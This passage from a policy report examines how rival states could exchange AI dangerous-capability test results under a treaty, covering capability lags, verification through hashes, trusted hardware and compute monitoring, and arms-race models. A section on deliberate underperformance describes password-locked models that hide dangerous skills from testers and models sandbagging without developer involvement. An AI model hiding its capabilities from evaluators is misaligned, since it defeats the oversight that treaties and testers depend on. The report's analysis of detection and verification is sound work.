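| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields combined | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall capability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber capability | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |

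UK AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, so the cyber gap seems to have narrowed since then. In November 2026, Amodei gave a longer estimate for AI in general, writing that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

These figures suggest that Chinese developers match an ordinary American frontier model's score within about a year, and perhaps within four months for cyberattacks. The range is wide partly because the lag depends on the test. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, so it probably overstated their lag slightly.

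A rival could take longer to reach a disclosed level for three reasons. The lags are the time between release dates, so a State A model that has spent months unreleased is further ahead than the table implies. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. And a rival that has caught up partly through distillation may slow down if American companies get better at preventing it.

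#### What keeps its value

Other parts of the result package lose their value at different rates. An elicitation technique is useful to State B until its own engineers discover it, and it may still work on models much stronger than M. Expert-written training data can stay useful through several generations of models. Dangerous answers in the transcripts stay useful longest, because a working procedure for making a nerve agent will still work after M is obsolete.

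### What each side gains from the exchange

State A would also read State B's results. Suppose it fears State B is hiding a strong model, and puts that model's capability at 155 with a standard deviation of 8. State B then reports that its best model scored 50. By the same method as before, State A's estimate falls to about 151.6, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. It now thinks State B is more than two months further behind than it had feared.

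If State A is ahead, State B learns from State A's report that a higher level of capability is possible and roughly how far away it is. State A learns from State B's report how much time its lead gives it. If State B reports scores by task, State A also learns where State B is weak, which could be useful in a conflict.

State A should treat the 50 as closer to a minimum, just as State B should treat M's 70. Commercial claims are more likely to be too high. For example, DeepSeek's published figures made its model look about six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's tests did. If State A has both a company's advertised results and a treaty report, it can treat the advertised results as a rough ceiling and the treaty report as a rough floor.

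Two countries may also learn very different amounts from identical reports. American officials can download the leading Chinese open-weight models and test them on their own servers, but Chinese officials can't do that with Claude or GPT. Washington would therefore learn little from a Chinese report on an open-weight model, while Beijing would learn more from an American report on a closed one. The exchange would be more even if both countries reported on their best unreleased models.

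Some former American officials think Washington would gain from contact even without formal reports. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that a country that shuts itself out loses the chance to understand the other side's vulnerability, "much less how to exploit it".

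Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States, and American critics of the talks worry that China would gain more from the exchange. According to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, a vocal camp in Washington thinks Beijing has an incentive to give up very little in direct talks. Chu's remark about exploiting vulnerabilities would be unlikely to reassure these critics. Kimmel himself thinks China is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control requires, and may see proposals for a deal as a covert way to contain its rise.

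Both worries could be right, since each government may have come mainly to listen. That would be a reason to exchange results in a fixed form. In conversation, a skilled delegation can learn a lot while saying little. If both governments must report the same metric from the same test, a government could do this only by refusing to report or submitting a false result.

Kimmel also polled 13 experts on which AI topics the two governments should discuss. Limiting AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats ranked near the top on combined ratings for value and feasibility. But the seven former officials in the group gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks, and this was not one of them. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but those who had negotiated with Beijing were more doubtful than those who had met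 Chinese experts unofficially.

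## Deciding what a verifier needs to see

State A has reported that M scored 70 against a limit of 80. If the score is real and the testing was thorough, State A is complying with the agreement. State B can't confirm either condition from the score alone, so it will ask for more information, and State A has to decide which requests it can reasonably refuse.

### The compliance question

State B wants to know whether M, properly tested, stays below 80, and whether M is the model State A is using. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set similar conditions for testing another country's model: the testers need the right model, the test must measure the right thing, and both sides must be able to protect their secrets. Scher and Thiergart think a developer's own report gives very little confidence by itself.

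State B has to establish five things, each with its own evidence.

| What State B must establish | Evidence that would help | What the evidence could give away |
|---|---|---|
| The score is real | A rerun of part of the test in front of inspectors | Little beyond the score |
| The testers tried hard | Effort, scaffold, fine-tuning data and reward design | Elicitation know-how |
| Nobody trained M to hold back | Access to M's weights, training data and training code | State A's best algorithms, and perhaps M itself |
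| The tested model is the one in use | Matching digital fingerprints | Almost nothing |
| State A isn't using a stronger model | Records of chip use, and intelligence | M's training compute and the location of data centres |

A test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The agreement therefore has to define "properly tested", for example as a minimum level of effort using the best methods either side knows. Otherwise State A could run a weak test and still technically comply.

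### Telling a serious 70 from a half-hearted one

If M could reach 85 but its testers stopped early and reported 70, their report would look the same as one from a serious test of a weaker model.

M's margin is also smaller than it looks. Going from 70 to 80 takes about 5.4 points on the capability scale used earlier. State A's testers gained 7.7 points by moving from ordinary prompting to their best elicitation. If they missed techniques that would add another 70% of that gain, M should be at the limit.

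Before the report, State B thought there was an 11% chance that M would score 80 or more. Assume the worst case, in which a State A with a model over the limit could always produce a lower score by holding back. Then State B would see a score below 80 whether or not State A was complying, and its estimate should stay at 11%. If State B could see enough of the testing to expose a false score nine times out of ten, a report that survived its checks would reduce the chance to

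(0.11 × 0.1) / (0.11 × 0.1 + 0.89) ≈ 0.012, or about 1%.

In this worst case, all the reassurance comes from the checks. The score is still good evidence that M can do at least this well, so State A could reveal a lot about M's capability without gaining any trust.

Knowing the testers' hours, the number of attempts and the computing budget would let State B rule out the least thorough tests. But a team can use a large budget badly. To judge whether it had, State B's engineers would want to see the scaffold, the fine-tuning data and the reward design, which are the parts that most need protection.

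State A could instead show how M's score rose with testing effort. Suppose its testers recorded the score each time they doubled their total hours. Scores of 52, 61, 67 and 70 would suggest that M was near its ceiling. If the scores were 52, 58, 64 and 70, two more doublings on that trend would take M to 82. These figures would reveal very little about the testers' techniques. However, State A could make them up, and even a genuine curve may flatten only because the testers ran out of ideas.

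### What reporting standards ask developers to disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It lists 28 things that a developer's public report should cover, and the team revised it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to question sets and similar benchmarks, not to controlled trials or red-teaming. It grades only the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

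The table shows the items most relevant to State B. STREAM is meant for public reports, so the sensitivity ratings are a judgement about what would matter between rivals.

| What STREAM asks for | How it would help State B | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions, answer format and marking method | Shows how hard the test was | Low |
| The exact version tested, and whether it matches the released one | Helps detect substitution | Low |
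| Which safeguards were on, and how hard testers tried to get past them | Shows whether refusals lowered the score | Low for a summary, high for the techniques |
| Number of runs and margin of error | Shows how much chance affected the score | Low |
| Results under other test conditions | Shows how much elicitation added | Medium |
| An example question and answer | Shows what the test measures | High unless redacted |
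| Prompts, scaffold, fine-tuning data and computing limits | Shows whether the elicitation was serious | High |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the effect of elicitation with an invented model. It scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% when testers also allow more computing time and keep the best of five answers. On the agreed test's scale, the same improvement would raise M from 70 to about 82.

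The standard lets developers leave sensitive details out of the public report if they give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then vouches for them. This works when readers trust the institute. State B would have little reason to trust one run by State A or its allies, so the two states would need a body that both accept.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares STREAM with the reports on three leading models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report gave some of the information. None of the three described its elicitation in full, gave an example question, or specified what results would have changed its conclusions about the model's capability. Reed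 and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld elicitation details because the details could help attackers or had commercial value.

These reports are old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Still, they chose these companies for being among the most open. If such companies won't publish their elicitation methods at home, a government is unlikely to share them with a rival.

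Details that seem minor can also change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, the independent evaluator that designed the test, later had both models identify every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier format had hidden. State B should therefore insist on knowing the answer format, which State A loses almost nothing by disclosing.

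### Deliberate underperformance and substitution

Besides stopping tests early, a developer could train a model to hide its dangerous abilities unless the user types a secret password, as Harack and colleagues describe. State A could submit such a model to any test and expect it to pass. Ordinary elicitation might not help, because without the password the model may show no trace of the hidden skill for testers to build on. Scher and Thiergart add that a model might underperform on purpose without its developer's involvement, which would mislead State A too.

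State B could search the training data and code for a password. It could also train small models with State A's method on data it already knows, measure how quickly they improve with size, and check whether M is suspiciously weak for its size. Both checks need access to State A's algorithms, which Harack and colleagues think may be the most sensitive information. They also say it is unclear whether even skilled inspectors with full access would catch a password-locked model without plenty of time and resources.

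Substituting another model is easier to detect. A computer can turn M's weights and code into a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the model. If the hash from the test matches the hash from the data centre where State A runs M, State B can tell that the models are the same without learning anything about the weights or code. The hashes must come from hardware State B trusts, because otherwise State A could send the same string twice.

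A strict match may be too demanding, since developers often keep changing a model after outsiders have tested it. SecureBio, for example, had a week in April 2026 to test two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the filter for biological content switched off. For cases like this, Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof record of changes, which could show that the current version differs only slightly from the tested one. But even a little fine-tuning on weapons data could raise M's score a lot, so State A should have to repeat the test after any fine-tuning on related subjects.

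It is harder for State A to show that it has no stronger model. As Harack and colleagues explain, a state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence. Fingerprints can only confirm what State A has declared, so they can't reveal a model on a server it never mentioned.

### Testing M without exposing it

Trusted hardware might let State B test M without seeing it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that runs only approved code and keeps its data secret, even from the machine's owner. Nvidia offers this feature on some AI chips under the name "confidential computing".

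Harack and colleagues propose combining such hardware with a neutral data centre that both states inspect and monitor. A test of M could go as follows.

1. State A's own data centre produces a fingerprint of the exact weights and code it is running.
2. State A sends an encrypted copy of M to the neutral data centre.
3. State B sends its test questions there, also encrypted.
4. The protected hardware checks the copy of M against the fingerprint, runs the test and releases only the result.

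State A wouldn't see the questions, and State B wouldn't see M. Harack and colleagues also describe a version that creates the fingerprints with special networking equipment instead of the AI chips. The two states could build this simpler equipment together, or at least inspect it thoroughly. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules about computing in data centres within a few years, with serious effort.

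#### Unproven security

Scher and Thiergart consider the basic problem nearly solved in theory, but doubt that existing chips could keep out a well-resourced state. In 2024, Nvidia's system worked on only one chip at a time and wasn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a system for confirming that the same model was trained, tested and used would take one to four years to develop, and possibly longer if the chips had unrepairable flaws.

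Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the overall design but equally blunt about the hardware's weaknesses. They say a capable state with unrestricted physical access to a machine may be able to defeat any protection in it. They knew of no civilian AI data centre that experts believed could withstand a serious attack by such a state. Their proposal therefore relies heavily on joint inspection and constant monitoring.

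State A would be putting M's weights at risk to avoid describing how it tested M. A leaked scaffold might shorten State A's lead by a few months, while leaked weights would give State B the whole model. Until the hardware has survived years of determined attacks by friendly experts, State A would be wise to try the system on older models first.

A state could also use the test itself to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a model recognises a particular military camouflage pattern, which could expose a weakness in the other side's forces. State A would therefore want to inspect the test before running it, while State B would want to keep the questions secret. Neutral inspectors could help, but their memories can't be wiped afterwards as a computer's can.

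#### Whose elicitation?

Even perfect hardware would not settle who tries to get the best performance out of M. If State A supplies the scaffold, State B can't tell whether it is the best one State A has.

State B could bring its own scaffold. If its team got 66 from M, State A's score of 70 would look credible. If the team got 78, State A's testers had either missed something or held back. State B would learn this without seeing any of State A's methods, so this is probably the most useful thing the hardware could do. But a score of 66 is only mildly reassuring, because State B's engineers don't know M and might do poorly with it. State A would also want to check any code that ran on M's weights, which could reveal some of State B's know-how.

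The test environment also limits what testers can try. Harack and colleagues warn that their system can't, by itself, verify computing that uses outside tools such as the internet. A cyber test can run on a closed practice network, but a biology test without web browsing might leave out one of the additions that OpenAI's worst-case tests found most useful. A stored collection of web pages would partly replace browsing. Fine-tuning inside the protected area is possible in principle, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to be complicated. For tests that need this much access, they think human inspectors working in a data centre both sides trust may be better.

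### Why monitoring can defeat an agreement

State A and State B face an old problem in arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries so often arm, even when an agreed limit would save both sides money, because monitoring good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that the other side can exploit. Fear of cheating alone can't explain the pattern, because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

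They express this in a mathematical model with two requirements. Monitoring must be open enough that cheating doesn't pay. It must also be closed enough that the monitoring side doesn't gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal that depends on the monitored side's cooperation is therefore possible only if

openness needed to deter cheating ≤ openness that is still safe.

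Without the danger on the right-hand side, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the two sides can add inspections until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to help overthrow. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, and senior American officials took this as a sign of guilt. State B could make the same mistake if it treated a refusal to show the scaffold as proof of cheating.

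Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They failed to limit air and land forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. A state with weak models may have a similar reason to avoid close monitoring.

The third case is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that their own side couldn't accept them. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. A protected test of M would similarly release a result while keeping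 the model hidden.

#### Applying the condition to M

A simple version of the first requirement compares what State A would gain by cheating unnoticed, G, with what it would lose if caught, L. If p is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay when

p ≥ G / (G + L).

If the gain and the loss are equal, State B needs at least a 50% chance of catching a false score. For the second requirement, suppose State B would abandon the agreement and start racing if it gained know-how worth more than two months of progress. The figures in the table are invented, except for the four months in the last row, which match the earlier estimate of State A's advantage in elicitation.

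| What State B sees | Chance of catching a false 70 | Know-how gained |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 5% | None |
| The score, plus hours, attempts, budget and the effort curve | 30% | Under a month |
| All of that, plus the scaffold | 55% | 3 months |
| The whole method | 75% | 4 months |

No row meets both requirements, because the first two reveal too little to deter cheating and the other two reveal too much to trust State B with. A deal would therefore need evidence besides documents about the test.

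The argument is about what each side believes, so better information could change the outcome. Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections partly because they concluded that their military used secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. Similarly, if State A learned that State B's engineers already used most of State A's techniques, State A could safely show more.

### How much other evidence can help

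Coe and Vaynman's condition applies to all the monitoring together, so evidence that is safer to share might make up for what State A withholds about its method. Harack and colleagues show how independent checks combine. If a cheater could beat one check 20% of the time and another 5%, it would beat both only 1% of the time.

Suppose a protected retest with State B's own scaffold has a 40% chance of exposing a false 70. Combined with the hours, budget and effort curve, the chance of detection becomes

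1 − 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.58, or 58%.

This is above the required 50%, and State B still hasn't seen the scaffold. But the calculation is valid only if the checks fail independently. A password-locked M would pass the retest and produce a convincing effort curve, so the true chance of catching this kind of cheating could be close to zero.

#### Monitoring compute

Compute monitoring addresses a different part of the question, whether State A has secretly trained a stronger model. Inspectors would count State A's AI chips, check its account of how it used them, and work out whether enough chip time was left over for another large training run.

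Suppose State A's chips can perform 10²⁷ operations a year and inspectors can account for 95% of them. That leaves 5 × 10²⁵ unaccounted for. If training a model that breaks the limit takes 10²⁶, the unaccounted-for compute isn't enough. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it would be enough in less than five months. Inspectors would have to account for a growing share of the chips to stay equally confident.

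The leftover compute would also easily be enough for extra elicitation or fine-tuning of M, which usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training. Chip records could confirm that State A used as much compute on testing as it claimed, but not that it used it well, so compute monitoring can't replace evidence about elicitation.

It also creates a security risk, because the records could reveal M's training compute. Militaries may refuse to reveal where their chips are. The states could reduce these risks by having the neutral data centre check the records and report only whether enough chip time was left for a violation.

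#### People and intelligence

Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal things that chip records would not, such as an order to stop testing early. The two verification reports disagree about how useful these sources would be. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective and note that they have a strong precedent. Harack and colleagues think they may work in open settings such as university research, but not in secret government projects, where the state can choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who might talk. If State A's government runs the work on M, Harack and colleagues' view seems more realistic.

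State B's intelligence agencies can look for signs that State A is using a model better than M. Scher and Thiergart think wide commercial use of a powerful model would be fairly easy to notice, but that two other important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect. The agreement bans help with serious cyberattacks, so the agencies could miss one of the violations State B most wants to catch.

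#### A wider safety margin

The two states could also reduce the monitoring they need by setting the limit well below the point of real danger. In the nuclear case, Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter less.

If the threshold for serious danger were a score of 90, M would have to be 13.5 points more capable than its reported 70 implies to reach it. State A's testers would have to have missed about 1.75 times as much as they gained from elicitation. State B could then accept a less detailed account of the method, because an ordinary mistake or a little slacking would be unlikely to hide a dangerous model. But deliberate underperformance could still hide one. A limit closer to the scores State B expects would also make even the verdict alone more revealing.

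## Judging whether disclosure would speed up or calm the race

Disclosure can also change how carefully both states work. Suppose State B learns from the score of 70 that M is probably ahead of its own best model. If the gap looks too wide to close, State B has less reason to take risks to catch up. If the gap looks small, State B may skip safety work to get ahead, and State A may do the same to stay ahead. Unlike the danger in Coe and Vaynman's condition, this one can hurt both states even if neither exploits what it learns.

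### A model of a race that can end in disaster

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a powerful but dangerous military technology. Each state has a research capability, x, which it can't change and which falls at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows it down, so its performance in the race is

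k = x − s.

The chance that state i beats state j is

P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)).

Here m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does, and if m is very large, the state with the better performance almost always wins.

The winner then puts the technology to use. This succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. When η is 1, a state regards its rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. State i's expected payoff is therefore

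s_i × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × s_j × P(j wins).

Suppose two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.9, and η is 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so its payoff is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. One state now considers cutting its safety level to 0.8.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning after the cut | Payoff after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 52.5% | 0.42 |
| m = 6 | 65% | 0.52 |
| m = 20 | 88% | 0.70 |

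At m = 1, the cut raises the chance of winning too little to justify the added risk. It becomes worthwhile when m passes about 2.5. But the other state can make the same calculation, and both will keep cutting until neither can gain by changing its safety level alone. Equal rivals who know they are equal stop at a safety level of 2/(mη), or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With m = 20 and η = 1, they stop at 0.1. The chance of disaster is then 90%, and each state's payoff has fallen from 0.45 to 0.05.

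A wide capability gap makes the race safer. At very high decisiveness, the leader's safety level approaches the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard's approaches (1 − η) times the leader's. With η = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses 0.2 and the laggard 0.1. If the gap is 0.5, the leader chooses full safety and the laggard chooses 0.5. The laggard is more careful when the gap is wide because it has little hope of winning and would rather see its rival succeed safely than cause a disaster.

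### When public information is more dangerous

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases. With no information, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. With private information, each knows only its own, and with public information, each knows both. Exchanging test results would move State A and State B from the private case towards the public one.

A race in which no state knows its own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own, because a state that can't tell whether it is strong or weak doesn't know whether cutting corners would help. But this doesn't help State A or State B, since both test their own models.

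In the private case, weak states cut safety because they expect to be behind, so most of the danger comes from races between two weak states. In the public case, most of it comes from races between states that are close together, even if both are strong. When m is high, two states that know they are nearly level can each change their odds of winning a lot with a small cut in safety. The temptation to make that cut fades quickly as m falls. States that don't know how close they are adjust their safety levels less.

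With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. In the table, giving up a tenth of the safety scale at m = 6 raises an even chance of winning to about 65%. An official could ask whether the people running the race believe a comparable cut in safety would help them that much. This is only a rough guide, because the threshold depends on μ and η.

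#### What the score of 70 does to State B's beliefs

Before State A reported, State B estimated about a 24% chance that M was within 3 points of State B's best model. Three points is a little over two months of progress at the assumed pace. The chance fell to about 21% after State A reported a score of 70. It would have risen to about 26% if State A had reported only "below 80".

So State B learns little from either report about whether the race is close. The score mainly changes which state it thinks is ahead. Whether that calms State B depends on whether a 6.5-point lead is large. We can't determine this from the model because nothing connects its capability scale to test scores.

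State A also learns from State B's score of 50. It had feared a stronger rival, so it raises its estimate of its own lead from 3.5 points to 6.9. In the model, a leader that discovers its lead is twice as large as it thought can do more safety work, which is an argument for exchanging results in both directions.

### Why an earlier model found more danger in openness

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached a bleaker conclusion with a very similar model. They found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a race between two teams:

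| Enmity | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, making capabilities public doubles the danger. The second row shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues noted. Public information can be safer than private when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill (small μ).

The two papers differ mainly in that Armstrong and colleagues assume the team with the best performance always wins. This is also true in the later model when m becomes infinite, so their warning still applies to races in which even the smallest lead is decisive.

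In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that such certainty is unrealistic for a new technology. Soviet scientists, for example, were behind in the race for the atomic bomb but had discovered that graphite could slow neutrons, which they then failed to use. The three researchers also point out that leading AI companies publish capability results and still spend heavily on safety. This is weaker evidence, because the companies may be trying to satisfy customers and regulators.

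Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race then becomes more dangerous in all three information cases, because each state gives up more by being cautious than it gains. This version fits weapons uplift better, since a second-best model can still help a terrorist. State A therefore has reason to care about State B's safeguards even if State A is sure of staying ahead.

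### What past races add

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles, compared with its own 40. Proof of the real numbers a few years earlier might have calmed the race.

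The United States learned in 1961 that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles, but this may not have calmed the race. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. A country that discovers it is far ahead doesn't always slow down, perhaps because its weapons programme has acquired its own budget and supporters.

The satellite race shows how openness can speed up competition. President Eisenhower gave the American programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then made it urgent, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its neighbours.

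These cases show that both reactions are possible, but they don't test the model. Each case has other plausible explanations, and nobody measured how decisive the races were. The missile build-up also fits the model poorly, because the main question there was how many weapons to build rather than how safely to develop them.

### Where the models depart from real states

#### States contain competing actors

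In both models, each side makes a single calculated choice, but in reality State B's companies, military, safety officials and politicians may read the score of 70 differently. A safety official might use it to argue for a joint slowdown, while a company might use it to ask for more chips and fewer rules.

Companies also race against domestic rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people. Once the market passes a critical size, the firms race even though they would be better off, on average, if none of them succeeded. News about a foreign rival may make little difference to firms already under that much pressure at home.

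#### A state that is behind can invest or attack

Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's capability at the start, reasoning that such races are usually too short for a state to expand its resources much. But State B could respond to M's score by buying more chips or improving its elicitation. This would speed it up without necessarily reducing safety. The United States responded to Sputnik partly in this way.

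A wide gap can also tempt the laggard to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to pause or to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. As in the earlier models, the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the states are nearly level. But in some conditions the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If disclosure made State A confident enough to slow down, State B might treat this as an opportunity.

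State B might also turn to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect states that fear being left behind to consider sabotaging their rival's AI programme or even attacking it with missiles. The 2023 model omits this option, so it may overstate how much a large lead would calm the race.

#### Results keep arriving

A treaty would produce a series of reports, and each state could adjust its behaviour after every one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a fixed speed, g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible when the best model gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms may be able to avoid it by advancing at speed g, each knowing that the other will race if it goes faster.

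Secrecy weakens that threat. If a firm's new models stay hidden for a time L, it can race and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival responds. With g = 0.5 and models hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. Reports on unreleased models like M would shorten L.

Seeing each other's progress quickly helps firms hold back only when the risk of disaster is moderate. If the risk is low enough, they race anyway, and if it is high enough, they can hold back even when they learn of each other's progress after long delays. Fudenberg and Koh designed the model for companies, but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

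*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that can't restart development once they stop and that learn of a rival's stopping only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both firms may race until disaster strikes. A shorter delay can also do harm when the firms trust each other only moderately, because each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the delay is shorter still, stopping first becomes safe again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make restraint harder, while a larger one would make it easier.

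Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about repeated dealings. In his models of the United States and China, they make competition worse, as do sudden "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Root, like Fudenberg and Koh, therefore makes restraint depend on a danger the two sides share. Regular reports could support that restraint, but they probably couldn't create it between governments that consider the danger small.

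### How decisive the AI race looks in 2026

Nobody has measured m for AI. The public argument is mostly about whether the first country to build much more capable AI would gain lasting dominance. That depends both on how much winning is worth, which the model includes in η, and on how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. For equal rivals, doubling either one halves the safety level they choose.

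#### Evidence for high decisiveness

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how an "intelligence explosion" could turn a short lead into a huge one, as AI systems help build better systems that speed up the work further. They think this may arguably have begun, because AI engineering now relies so much on coding agents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if progress became that fast. The sharp acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining results during 2026 fits this view, though it doesn't show that a leader would extend its lead over rivals.

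Decisiveness also tends to rise as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort had very uncertain results. By 1942 the United States could forecast accurately how long the work would take, and the race had become more dangerous. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, but Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect AGI within ten years. This weakens the case for openness that rests on AI being at an early stage.

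#### Evidence for low decisiveness

So far, rivals have caught up quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States gained no durable lead in capability, despite having about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracting $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. The official tests of Chinese models in 2026 found lags of about four to eight months.

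Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that current security can't stop a state from stealing a model, so a leader might not keep its advantage. They also say military strength might depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

But quick catching up also keeps the two countries close together, and if the race turns out to be decisive, that is when public information is most dangerous. Before treating quick catching up as reassuring, an official also needs to judge whether AI-driven research is about to make short leads matter more.

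#### What the participants believe

States choose their safety levels according to how decisive they think the race is. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he thinks the stakes are very high. They also argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American report of an unexpectedly strong model could persuade China to enter the race fully, a possibility that none of the two-state models captures.

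Some industry leaders seem willing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Anthropic later delayed pretraining without waiting for others, which suggests that its leaders don't consider six weeks decisive, or that they think the safety work is worth the delay. The delay is weak evidence of what a government would do if it believed its security was at stake.

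### Why harm to national security is a firmer reason for caution

Guest and Williams noted that the 2013 and 2023 models gave different results and rested on the assumption that developers act as coherent decision-makers. Racing might be most intense when states overestimate their rivals, but Guest and Williams weren't sure that disclosure would make overestimates less common. They therefore called harm to national security a "significantly more robust reason" to worry about unintended disclosure than racing.

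That judgement still stands after the 2026 models, which strengthen the case for timely reports in some conditions. Nobody can yet say whether the United States and China meet those conditions. It is much easier to predict that State B's engineers would benefit from M's scaffold, however decisive the race is.

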